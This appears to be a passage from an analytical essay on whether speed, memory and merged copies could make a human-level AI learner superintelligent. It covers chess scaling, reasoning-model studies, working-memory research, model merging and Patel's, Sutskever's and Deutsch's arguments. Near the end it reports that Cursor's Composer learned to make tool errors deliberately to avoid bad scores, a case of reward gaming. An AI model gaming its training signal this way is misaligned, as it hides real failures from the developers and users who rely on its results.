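Other measurements mostly lie between these two figures. When Stockfish's developers gave one copy eight times as long to think as another in one-minute games, it gained 218 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling, winning 561 games, losing 5 and drawing 434. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found nearly the same gain per doubling in the history of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, when a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points. The historical figure probably overstates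 the effect of computing power alone, since programmers also improved their methods. A newer version of *Useful data* shows the decline again: searching to a depth of 8 moves instead of 7 adds about 190 points, but going from 17 to 18 adds only about 52.

Chess itself probably causes part of the decline. As both players get better, they draw more of their games, and even perfect play may not beat a very good opponent. In a field without this ceiling, such as mathematics, extra thought might help for longer.

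The Princeton post is more pessimistic. It observes that chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years while computing power grew exponentially, and suspects that other kinds of thinking, including the design of better machines, have similarly poor returns. The observation is correct, but the line is straight partly because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of scoring by ten, so the 242 points gained from tenfold computing power multiply them by about four. That is still a diminishing return, but it sounds much less discouraging than comparing a straight line with an exponential.

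Games with unequal thinking time also show how much extra speed a weaker method needs to match a stronger one. Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in ten-second games, and about 16 times as long in one-minute games. A thousandfold speed advantage would easily be enough in both cases, so a fast mind can beat a moderately better one. The increase from 6 to 16 is less favorable to premise 3, because the better method became more valuable when both programs had longer to think. The hardest intellectual problems take people years, so on those a fast mind may need a far greater speed advantage to make up for a worse method.

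### Longer thinking in reasoning models

Language models provide evidence from a wider range of tasks. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and its developers can let it write for longer. This is roughly what a fast mind does when it thinks for longer before the same deadline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Snell and colleagues, who found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens the model writes:

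accuracy ≈ a × log(tokens) + b

Here a and b are constants that differ from task to task. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and gains 5 percentage points each time its thinking doubles. A 1,000-fold increase, or about ten doublings, would bring it to 90%. Two more doublings would bring it to 100%, so the rule has to fail eventually. Snell and colleagues found that, on each task, extra thinking helps much less beyond a certain amount.

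More recent models also level off as they think longer. *GIM* (2026), a test whose tasks combine several mental abilities, compares models at different thinking-time settings. Going from low to medium raised the average ability score by 0.42 on spatial and intuitive tasks, 0.37 on quantitative ones and only 0.17 on tasks about satisfying constraints. If a model had an even chance of answering a question correctly, a gain of 0.42 would raise that chance to about 60% under the simplest scoring model of this kind, and a gain of 0.17 would raise it to about 54%. For GPT 5.4 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, going from the high setting to the highest added 0.012, which could easily be chance. Similarly, more reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 once the harness preserved the model's earlier thoughts.

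Longer thinking can even do harm. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that models sometimes abandoned correct answers for wrong ones as their reasoning continued. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) likewise found that longer reasoning may be redundant or harmful, even though it often improves average performance. The fix is fairly simple in principle, because a model that stopped at the right time would keep its correct answer. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, R1-32B kept improving for longer than s1-32B, a model of the same size, so the point where more thinking stops helping depends partly on training.

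So the fast mind need not level off where current models do. A person with a year to spend on a problem checks their work, starts again from a different assumption, and learns a new technique if they seem to need one, rather than only extending one line of reasoning. All of this takes time, and the fast mind has plenty. But people also get stuck, and someone who has made no progress for a month may need a fact they never learned or a colleague's suggestion more than another month alone.

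## What better memory adds

Someone who is stuck because they lack a fact needs a better memory more than extra time. Long-term memory determines how much a mind can recall, and working memory determines how much it can relate at once. Premise 3 assumes the hypothetical system is superhuman in both.

### Perfect recall

A system that had read every medical paper and could recall them all perfectly would never have to relearn anything. It could also connect fields whose members don't read one another's work. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, which reduces circulation to the fingers, have unusually viscous blood. He proposed fish oil as a treatment without doing any experiment, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support.

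A mind that remembered both sets of papers would have the two facts available, along with a vast number of useless combinations. Ten thousand findings form about 50 million pairs. A person spending a minute on each pair would need over 400 working years, and a mind 1,000 times faster would need about five months. If the discovery required three findings instead of two, even the faster mind would need nearly 1,400 working years. It would have to know which facts are worth combining, and recall doesn't provide that knowledge.

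*The Importance of Forgetting and Limited Memory* (Macroresilience, 2011) argues that an exceptional memory can get in the way of thinking. Its main example is the Russian journalist Shereshevsky, whose memory the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria found to be almost unlimited. When Luria gave him rows of digits that counted upwards (1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, and so on), he memorised them without noticing the pattern. Macroresilience adds that small memories may help infants by shielding them from things they aren't ready to interpret. Neither point is a strong reason to expect perfect recall to harm a machine. Shereshevsky's memories came to him as vivid images whether he wanted them or not, whereas a computer can leave a record unread until it needs it. Trainers can also start a machine on simple material instead of limiting its memory.

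### Can tools replace a better memory?

People already have libraries and computers, so the system's advantage over a well-equipped person may be smaller than it seems. Chollet made this argument in a 2026 post, which Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet thinks people are already close to the upper limit of intelligence as he defines it. He grants that machines will have advantages in speed, working memory and recall, but calls these "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools".

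A search engine largely substitutes for better long-term memory, since a doctor can use one to find almost any published fact in seconds. But it helps only when someone thinks to search. A specialist in Raynaud's syndrome who had never thought of fish oil would not have looked it up, but one who remembered the papers on it might have made the connection unprompted.

Towell considers the claim about working memory the weakest part of Chollet's argument. Someone can write 500 variables in a notebook and look up any of them, but can still only think about how a few of them are related at a time. Towell argues that this person would miss a pattern that involves all 500 and doesn't show up in any small group of them.

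A hall light with three switches has a pattern of this kind. Flipping any one switch changes the lamp, so the lamp is on whenever an odd number of switches are up. Suppose someone who doesn't know the wiring has a record of every combination:

| Switch A | Switch B | Switch C | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Down | Off |
| Up | Down | Down | On |
| Down | Up | Down | On |
| Down | Down | Up | On |
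| Up | Up | Down | Off |
| Up | Down | Up | Off |
| Down | Up | Up | Off |
| Up | Up | Up | On |

Switch A is up in four rows, and the lamp is on in two of them, so knowing A alone doesn't help predict the lamp. A and B are both up in two rows, and the lamp is on in one of them, so knowing both doesn't help either. The lamp can be predicted only from all three switches together, and they predict it perfectly.

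Now suppose that a panel has 500 switches, of which 20 control the lamp in this way. Knowing the positions of any 19 of those 20 doesn't help predict the lamp, and there are about 3 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 switches from 500, too many to try. A person with a notebook could still find the 20 by using the method that schools teach for simultaneous equations, which is to combine two records so that one switch cancels out, and repeat until only the answer is left. This needs slightly more than 500 varied records and uses only two at a time. By hand it would take tens of millions of small steps, or several years of full-time work at one step a second, while a computer would take less than a second.

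Towell is therefore wrong that such a pattern must stay invisible. With a suitable method, working on paper can make up for a small working memory, though it takes longer, and the delay would be small for a fast mind. But to find the method, somebody first has to suspect that the switches act together in this particular way, and a mind that could consider hundreds of them at once might suspect it much sooner.

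The reply's real example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how thousands of its parts affect one another, and Towell argues that people failed to predict it for decades because the problem doesn't fit into human working memory. But AlphaFold is also a tool that people built and biologists now use, so it supports Chollet's claim too. A biologist who uses it gets the shape without the reasoning behind it, and has to wait for someone to build another tool for a different kind of problem. A mind with that much working memory could apply it to any problem immediately.

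### How many things people can relate

Psychologists have measured how many variables people can consider together. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) used graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, if a fertiliser helps in clay soil but not in sand, that is a two-way interaction. If that difference appears only in wet years, the interaction is three-way. The participants were 30 academics and graduate students used to reading such data. They became slower and less accurate when the graphs went from three-way to four-way interactions, and did no better than chance on a five-way interaction.

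The graphs stayed in front of them, so they didn't have to remember the data. This supports the objection that storage alone isn't enough, although people can often avoid the limit by simplifying. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of velocity, which relates distance and time. A driver can treat it as a single number on a dial, which leaves room to think about other things. But the number alone doesn't show how velocity would change if the journey took longer, so the driver temporarily loses access to the relation between distance and time.

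*Is the Correlation between Storage Capacity and Matrix Reasoning...* (Domnick, Zimmer and colleagues, 2017) tests an external notepad more directly. In the study, 85 students solved puzzles in which a grid of patterns followed three rules and the last pattern was missing. In one version, the students could build up their answer on the screen as they worked out each rule, so the screen served as a notepad. In the other, they had to solve the whole puzzle in their heads before entering anything. They applied an average of 28.9 of the 48 rules correctly with the notepad and 26.2 without it.

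The notepad helped a little, but it didn't reduce the advantage of a larger memory. The researchers had separately tested how many objects each student could keep in mind, and this capacity correlated with success about equally with the notepad (0.28) and without it (0.27). Each puzzle had only three rules, so the notepad may not have relieved students' memory much. A harder test might have had a different result.

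### Working memory and reasoning

If notes can't fully replace working memory, a much larger one might make a mind better at reasoning. The best-known evidence is from Kyllonen and Christal's *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?* (1990), which tested reasoning and working memory in four groups of between 412 and 723 people. Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* describes one of the memory tasks. A participant sees the letters H, N and C, then the instruction "add 4", and has to answer with the letters four places later in the alphabet, which are L, R and G. The adding is easy, but remembering one result while working out the next is hard.

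Kyllonen and Christal found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between working memory and reasoning, which means the two abilities shared about 64% to 81% of their variation. They weren't identical, however, because reasoning was more closely related to general knowledge, and working memory to processing speed.

Later researchers disagreed about how strongly working memory and intelligence are connected. Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, combined 86 samples and found a much lower average. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, report two replies that raised the estimate again.

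| Analysis | Correlation | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Kyllonen and Christal's four studies | 0.80 to 0.90 | 64% to 81% |
| Ackerman and colleagues' 86 samples | 0.48 | 23% |
| A reply using 14 other sets of data | 0.72 | 52% |
| A reanalysis of the data from the 86 samples | 0.85 | 72% |

Much of the difference probably comes from method. The higher figures are from analyses that combine several tests of each ability, which reduces the influence of any one test's peculiarities. But some of them may be too high. Hagemann and colleagues point out that early studies used arithmetic in both the memory tests and the reasoning tests, so people who were good at arithmetic did well on both. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* (Chuderski, 2022) describes a study in which a correlation of 0.94 fell to 0.74 once the researchers controlled for motivation, anxiety, openness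 to experience and age. In another study, working memory and reasoning shared all their variation under a strict time limit, but only 36% when people had almost unlimited time. This suggests that extra time can partly make up for a small working memory, as it did with the switches.

### Does a larger working memory cause better reasoning?

A correlation between working memory and fluid intelligence doesn't show that working memory is the cause. Burgoyne, Hambrick and Altmann (2019), in *Is working memory capacity a causal factor in fluid intelligence?*, call the causal explanation the capacity hypothesis. It holds that people with more working memory succeed at demanding tasks because they can keep more goals, hypotheses and partial solutions in mind. But good reasoners might do well on memory tests because they find better strategies, or a third factor such as control over attention might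 explain both.

Hagemann and colleagues tested the causal explanation by interfering with working memory. They randomly divided 60 students into four groups and gave them all a standard reasoning test of pattern puzzles. One group had to say a random digit every second while solving the puzzles, which occupies the part of working memory that directs attention. This group solved fewer puzzles, and the interference explained 15% of the variation in scores. Repeating "1, 2, 3, 4" or pressing keys in a fixed order made no clear difference.

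The researchers then repeated the experiment with memory tests in place of the puzzles, and the interference explained 40% of the variation. If reasoning were only working memory, the two effects should have been about the same size. The experiment is good evidence that taking away working memory harms reasoning, but weaker evidence that adding more would help. Similarly, removing a quarter of a cook's kitchen would slow the cook down, but a kitchen ten times the size might not make the cook faster.

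Researchers have tried to increase people's working memory through training. In an early study, people practised a memory task for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days, and their reasoning scores rose more than those of people who did no training. The comparison was unfair, because people who know they are in a training programme may try harder in the final test. *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects in cognition and neuroimaging* explains that analyses typically find no such benefit when they look separately at studies with an active control group, whose members do some other activity. *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, a six-week randomised trial with both an active and an untrained control group, found no convincing improvement in reasoning or even in other measures of working memory.

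The largest analysis of working memory training, *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*, covers 145 comparisons from 87 publications. According to a summary by Hagemann and colleagues, training raised scores on unpractised memory tests by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 62nd percentile. Scores on tests more closely related to intelligence rose by less than 0.1 standard deviations. If a correlation of 0.7 between working memory and reasoning existed entirely because better memory improves reasoning, the memory gain should have raised reasoning scores by about 0.2 standard deviations.

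The shortfall counts against the simplest version of the capacity hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because people may learn tricks for memory tests through practice without enlarging their capacity. These studies also provide little evidence about a capacity far outside the human range. In Domnick and colleagues' colour test, the students' estimated capacities ran from 1.3 to 4.5 objects. Nobody knows how well a relationship found among people in that range would predict the abilities of a mind that could relate 500.

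### Whether memory and learning can be separated

Working memory seems to matter for learning as well as for reasoning, which is a problem for the idea of a system with superhuman memory but only human-level skill acquisition. In *Role of Cognitive Factors in the Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, Kyllonen and Woltz (1990) reviewed studies for the US Air Force on who learns new skills most easily. They found no other cognitive factor as important as working memory.

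In one study, people learned about logic gates, the components that turn incoming electrical signals into an outgoing one. An AND gate gives a high signal only if all its inputs are high. Kyllonen and Woltz counted ten separate statements that a beginner has to keep in mind to apply this rule, plus four more about the problem at hand. With practice, the beginner stores the rule in long-term memory as a single step and has less to keep in mind. After 10 to 15 minutes of instruction, participants had to predict the output of individual gates. Their accuracy correlated at 0.69 with their score on one of the working memory tests, which had nothing to do with electronics.

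Another study followed 330 people as they practised a sequence of judgements about numbers. The correlation between working memory and accuracy was 0.44 in the first block of practice and 0.22 in the eleventh. So working memory mattered most while the skill was new, which is also when sample efficiency matters.

The hypothetical system learns as efficiently as a person but has a much larger working memory. If working memory is part of what makes a good learner, the system should learn better than a person, and the description is contradictory. For example, a trainee radiologist who can compare only two or three scans at a time might need 200 of them to notice a faint sign of disease. A trainee with otherwise the same ability who could compare all the scans at once might notice it after 40, and would then be learning more efficiently than a person.

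More working memory may not always help. Towell argues that the small size of human working memory forces people to simplify what they experience, and that this produces abstract ideas and general rules. If so, a mind that could hold every detail might have less need to look for rules. But people with more working memory tend to be better at reasoning and at learning rules, so any such disadvantage must be small or begin beyond the human range.

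The description is coherent if "as efficiently as a person" sets a minimum. The more exact form of premise 1 already sets one, because it requires the machine to need at most as many examples and attempts as a capable adult. This reading also makes premise 3 more plausible, since a system that learns better than people is more likely to overtake the best of them. But if it did, that wouldn't show that speed and memory are enough without better learning, because its memory would have improved its learning.

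A system using its whole superhuman memory could still need exactly as many examples as a person, but only if it were worse than a person at some other part of learning and this cancelled out the benefit of its memory. Such a system would differ from a human mind in more than its memory.

### What current models do with long contexts

Language models are already such mixtures. Some have context windows of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, while *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* reports that people can relate at most about four items in a single decision. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a model can have a fact in its window without relating it to the others. Tests from 2026 show that relating facts is harder for models than holding them.

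*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models on document collections of different lengths. Accuracy fell fastest on questions that required combining facts from several documents. One model, Qwen3 Coder, answered 93% of these correctly when the collection was 32,000 tokens long but only 61% at 200,000 tokens. The position of a fact can also matter. In *General Decision Models* (2026), three models made least use of evidence near the middle of texts that were at most about 16,000 tokens long.

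The difficulty of the task also affects how much of the context window a model can use. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested several leading models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on texts of 128,000 tokens or more. Several did quite well on the easier tasks, but every model's performance collapsed as the tasks got harder. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tested models as agents, which have to use tools and keep track of what they find. Most scored above 70% when the description of their surroundings took up 8,000 tokens, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 96%, but accuracy dropped quickly as the descriptions grew.

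Some models handle long texts much better than others. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Most models' scores fell steadily up to 128,000 tokens. Between there and a million, some lost only another 5 to 15 points, while others fell sharply. These tests don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do considerably better.

Language models, like people, can't always replace working memory with notes. *AgentLongBench* (2026) compared models that had their whole history in the context window with models that stored it outside and looked up the parts that seemed relevant. The models with external memory generally did worse. The test's puzzles required every earlier clue, so a model couldn't complete the deduction if its search missed some of them. GPT-6 Astra also did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its earlier reasoning.

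## What copying and merging add

Even a perfect memory holds only what one mind has experienced or read. If an AI's owner could combine the experience of many copies, the resulting system would have skills that no single copy had learned. Patel thinks this could make an ordinary learner superintelligent. He first argued for it in a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), raised it with Sutskever in their November interview, and returned to it in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*.

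### Patel's argument

The argument has four premises of its own:

1. An AI model can learn any job by doing it, about as well as a person can.
2. Its owner can run enough copies to put some in every kind of job.
3. The owner can combine what the copies learn into one model, with little loss.
4. A model that can do every job in the economy is functionally a superintelligence.

If all four are true, the model would become functionally superintelligent as it spread through the economy, even if nobody improved its learning algorithm. Patel's argument doesn't depend on any single copy thinking better than a person does.

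He needs the copies to merge, because otherwise they would be a workforce of specialists, much like the human one. Merging also differs from speed and memory in the ordinary sense, since speed gives a mind more time for its own thoughts and perfect memory retains only what one individual has experienced.

Merging would avoid some of the waiting that holds back a fast mind. A copy that teaches has to wait until summer to see how its class did, but a thousand copies in different schools would gain a thousand school years of experience by then. The advantage is greatest for rare events. If one patient in 100,000 has a certain disease, a doctor who sees 3,000 patients a year would meet a case about every 33 years, while 10,000 copies at the same pace would meet about 300 cases a year. A model that combined their experience would soon know the disease better than any living doctor, even though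 each copy learned no better than a person. This is the best reason to think that merging could take a human-level learner past the best human experts, and not just teach it more occupations.

Each additional copy would add less. Patel expects the first thousand copies working as consultants to learn a great deal, the next thousand to learn less, and the millionth to learn perhaps nothing new.

Patel thought the model could become superintelligent "quite rapidly". In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt found this reasonable, but warned that it might take longer if such efficient learning needed a lot of computation. He estimated that the brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a human lifetime, and expected AI companies to use 10²⁷ in a single training run before long. If a machine needed no more computation to learn than a brain does, that would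 be enough for over 3,000 lifetimes of learning.

### How copies could pool what they learn

The simplest method is to share notes. *Learning on the Job* tested this with two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, which dealt with simulated bank customers. After each conversation, a model wrote a rule for handling that situation. When each model received the other's rules, Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 7. These gains probably overstate the benefit, because the models had written the rules after seeing the correct solutions to the same tasks. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system. They cite earlier research in which a model did worse with another model's notes than with none, because the notes included the stylistic shortcuts of the model that wrote them.

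Notes are also a poor way to pass on skills that are hard to write down. Patel compares using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing advice for the next. He thinks nobody would learn to play this way. Merging such skills requires changing the model's weights.

One way to do this is to train a single model on records from all its copies. Cursor, which makes programming tools, already does so with its model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and checks that the new version hasn't got worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so something the model learns from one programmer can reach all the others on the same day. In a comparison on real users,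 the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The gains are small for so much data, and all the copies do the same kind of work.

Another way is to turn notes into changes in the weights. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had small models play two text games without knowing the rules. The models wrote down lessons from their games, and these notes helped until they took up too much of the context window. The researchers then trained each model to act without the notes as it would have acted with them. This raised its success rate further and made room for new notes.

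Dong and colleagues found that training the models on their own answers caused less forgetting than training them on answers written with the help of the notes. But in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026), when a model failed a task on every attempt, training on its own answers barely helped, whereas training on answers written with help still taught it a lot. Someone merging a new trade into a model may therefore have to choose between a method that protects old skills and one that teaches new ones well.

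Developers can also let copies train separately and then combine their weights. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *BACAM*, merged four specialists one after another. The specialists shopped online, used software tools, searched for information and did household tasks in a simulated home. For each weight, the method chooses a number between 0 and 1, called a gate:

merged weight = current weight + gate × (specialist's weight − current weight)

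If a weight is 0.40 in the current model and 0.60 in the new specialist, a gate of 0.25 moves it a quarter of the way, to 0.45. The method sets the gates by running the merged model on old and new tasks, then adjusting them so that the model behaves more like the specialist on the new task and stays close to the earlier model on the old ones. Where these aims conflict, the method limits the change. Even a slight change can matter, because one different action changes what the agent sees afterwards.

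The final model succeeded at 62.8% of tasks on average, compared with 41.1% for the best rival method. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rival used only the weights, while Li and colleagues' method could practise in all four settings. The result is still good evidence that one model can absorb several specialists in turn, though an economy has far more than four occupations.

In other experiments, merging harmed performance. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) reports that one specialist's performance fell substantially as weight changes from other specialists were gradually added to it. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) reports seven merges that were destructive at the usual setting, six of them between publicly available specialists. Its measure of interference grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training, so four times as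 much training would roughly double it.

This is a problem for Patel, because copies that spend months in different jobs would have a lot of separate training. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found the same problem in image models. Specialists trained for 2,048 steps averaged 90.0% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for those trained for 256 steps. But under three common merging methods, merging the less trained specialists produced a model about 3% more accurate than merging the more trained ones. Merging often, before the copies diverge much, might avoid some of this loss, and Cursor's five-hour cycle does something similar.

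*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the benefit of merging specialists within a subject came from the first five or six, and that larger models needed fewer. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting, the main technical obstacle to merging, "totally curable". Nobody has yet shown this for a model that works in many occupations.

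By late 2026, developers could share written lessons between models, update one model every few hours from many users' sessions, and merge a few narrowly specialized models. They had not shown that one model could learn from months of experience in hundreds of different jobs while keeping its old skills.

Learning each job in the first place was also still difficult. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gave AI agents 120 series of five assignments, covering 89 professional roles. An agent had to pass each assignment to reach the next, and could draw on what it had learned from earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second attempt. Its weights stayed frozen, and the test didn't include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, so the figures may understate what AI could do by the end of the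 year.

### Secrets and contradictory lessons

Confidentiality would limit merging even with better algorithms. A copy that works for a law firm learns the firm's clients' secrets, and another copy may work for the firm on the other side of the same case. Neither firm would let the AI company train a shared model on everything its copy saw.

Human employees face a similar restriction when they change jobs. They may take their negotiating skill with them but not the old employer's price list. An AI company can enforce this distinction fairly well with written notes. The memory system in *Learning on the Job* has separate stores with their own access rules, so one customer's notes need not reach another. Knowledge in a model's weights cannot be separated this way, and a model that has learned from a confidential document may reveal it later. The company would have to remove the secrets before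 training, and in some jobs little would be left to train on. Patel himself thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs depends on company-specific skills.

Lessons can also contradict each other. A copy in London learns to drive on the left, and a copy in Paris learns to drive on the right. Both are correct, but a compromise between them would be dangerous in either city. The merged model has to learn when each rule applies, which is easy in this example but hard when nobody knows why two hospitals get good results from opposite procedures.

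Sometimes one copy is wrong, and merging can spread its mistake to all the others. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer had used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make such errors on purpose when it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by penalizing the errors. In a human profession, a bad habit like this would take years to spread, and many people would never pick it up.

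### What many minds achieve together

Even without merging, copies can be useful because there are many of them, but how useful depends on the work. In Sumner's translation of Bun, the copies of Claude worked on different parts of the program, and it didn't matter that they all thought alike. A problem that needs one very good idea is harder to divide among copies.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a single game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They had a day for each move, discussed it in an online forum, heard suggestions from four strong young players and then voted. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, but said that he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd played far better than its average member could have, but working together did not bring it up to Kasparov's level.

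The game is weak evidence about AI copies, because most of the voters were much worse players than Kasparov, and careless guesses counted as much as well-reasoned votes. A large team of copies would be as able as the original and could read one another's analysis in full. The game does show that numbers alone may not make up for a difference in ability.

Research has grown harder even for large groups of very able people. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated that maintaining the usual pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years. On that trend, using copies to increase the number of researchers a thousandfold would offset about 130 years of growing difficulty at the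 old pace of progress. If the copies made discoveries faster, they would reach the harder problems sooner, so the benefit would be large but much smaller than a lasting thousandfold speed-up.

Copies of one mind have the further problem that they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose N agents estimate a quantity, and their errors have a correlation of r. Averaging their estimates helps only as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

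effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

| Agents | No correlation | Correlation of 0.05 | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 |

With a correlation of 0.2, even a million agents would provide no more evidence than five independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a small trial to estimate how many members of a team of language models contribute independent evidence. In some teams extra agents keep adding evidence, while in others the total cannot exceed a fixed limit. The title refers to the French engineer Max Ringelmann, who found that people pulling on a rope each pull less hard as the team grows.

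*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found diminishing returns from adding agents, in both identical and mixed teams. Variety helped reliably only when the agents reached correct answers by different routes, since more varied wrong answers are of little use. The agents in these experiments voted or debated, so the results may not apply to teams that divide up a long project.

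Running many copies helps more when someone can check their answers. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and a proof checker can pick it out. But if every copy has the same blind spot and so can't find the proof, adding copies doesn't help.

Sutskever made a similar point when Patel asked what a million copies of him would achieve. He expected diminishing returns, because "you want people who think differently rather than the same". He thought AI models were so alike because companies had trained them on much the same data. Making agents compete, he thought, might push them towards different approaches.

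Working in different jobs would also make the copies differ, but each merge would give them all the same knowledge and perhaps the same habits of thought. An owner who wanted original ideas might do better to merge facts and routine skills while keeping several distinct versions of the model for research. The owner would then have several models rather than the single one in Patel's argument.

### One mind or an organisation

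A company is not usually called a mind, even if its employees can together do every job. Patel explored the difference between the two in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The head of a large company today learns about it mostly through summaries and filtered reports. Patel imagines a central AI that sends out specialised copies and merges what they learn back into itself, so that the company looks from outside like "a unified intelligence". He was only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such companies would work.

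The copies are closer to one mind the more of their combined knowledge each can use in a single train of thought. If they only share notes, a copy has to think to search for what the others know, so it would probably miss a connection between facts that different copies had learned, like Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. If they share weights, one copy might recall both facts without searching. The methods that existed in late 2026 would therefore produce something closer to a very capable organisation with excellent files. Complete merging would produce something closer to one mind working in many places, although each copy would still have its own current thoughts.

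Under definitions that judge a system by its results, Patel's model could be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense even if no copy is smarter than a person. But matching the people who now do each job wouldn't be enough, so the model would have to gain a lot from combining fields, learning from rare cases or running many copies.

The difference does matter for work that is hard to divide, such as a long proof, and to whoever has to control the system. *What fully automated firms will look like* suggests that copies would not pursue their own interests at the company's expense, as employees sometimes do. A note in the essay adds that shareholders would have a worse problem than today, because the AIs running the company would know everything and the shareholders almost nothing. Copies of one model could also all overlook a mistake that colleagues who think differently might notice.

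Sutskever doubts that a single model will do everything. He expects competing companies to spend heavily on making their AIs excellent at different things, such as litigation, and thinks a rival would then not want to learn the same thing from scratch. When Patel objected that one company could assign a copy to every job, Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that it would not happen.

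Sutskever was similarly cautious when Patel asked whether spreading such learners through the economy would cause an intelligence explosion. He replied that rapid economic growth was likely but that its pace was hard to know. Businesses would have strong reasons to use workers that learn so quickly, but regulation might hold them back in some countries, and countries with friendlier rules would grow faster. Millions of AI copies working separately could produce this growth without merging into one mind.

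## Whether a mind could surpass ours in more than speed and memory

Speed, memory and copying would let the hypothetical system do more of the thinking that people already do. Critics who say that a superintelligence needs a better kind of thinking assume that one exists, which François Chollet and the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, dispute. Deutsch argues that no mind could understand anything that people could not in principle understand. Chollet argues that no mind could learn much more efficiently than people do.

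To show that minds can differ only in speed and memory, one would have to show both that no mind could understand ideas we can't and that no mind could learn more efficiently than we do. The first doesn't imply the second, because a mind that could understand only what we can might still work it out from a hundredth of the evidence. Nor does the second imply the first, since a mind might learn no more efficiently than we do and still grasp ideas we can't understand.

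### Deutsch on what people can understand

Deutsch explained his view to Patel in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*. It comes down to three premises:

1. A human brain is a universal computer, so only its speed and memory limit which programs it can run.
2. People can extend their speed and memory to match any other mind's, by using the same technology.
3. People can create any explanation that any mind can create.

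Therefore no mind can understand something that people in principle cannot.

The first premise uses Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that a single simple machine, with enough memory, can imitate any other computing machine step by step. A home computer from 1985 could run today's best chess program and choose the same moves, given enough storage and time. Deutsch thinks the brain is a machine of this kind. He responds to the objection that love or mathematical insight might need special hardware that only some minds have. Such a part of the brain, he argues, affects the rest only through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that computed the same signals and chemical changes could replace it, so a person born without that part could gain the ability.

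In practice people are far from universal. A person following a program by hand at one step a second would need about 32 million years to match one second of a machine running at 10¹⁵ steps a second. Deutsch grants this, and says that many cases of the travelling salesman problem would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he distinguishes a shortage of time or memory from an inability to compute something, and thinks technology can make up the shortage.

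However, using a machine isn't the same as understanding its results. A clerk with a large enough rule book could translate a Chinese letter by following instructions, without learning what it was about. To give the clerk understanding, the extra hardware would have to become part of the clerk's own thinking. The claim is then weaker than it first sounds, because it is only that people could turn themselves into minds that understand the results.

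Deutsch believes much the same about apes. He guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect, even though it has far less memory than a person. That doesn't make apes as intelligent as people already. The two premises about hardware don't distinguish us from apes, so the argument depends on the premise about explanations.

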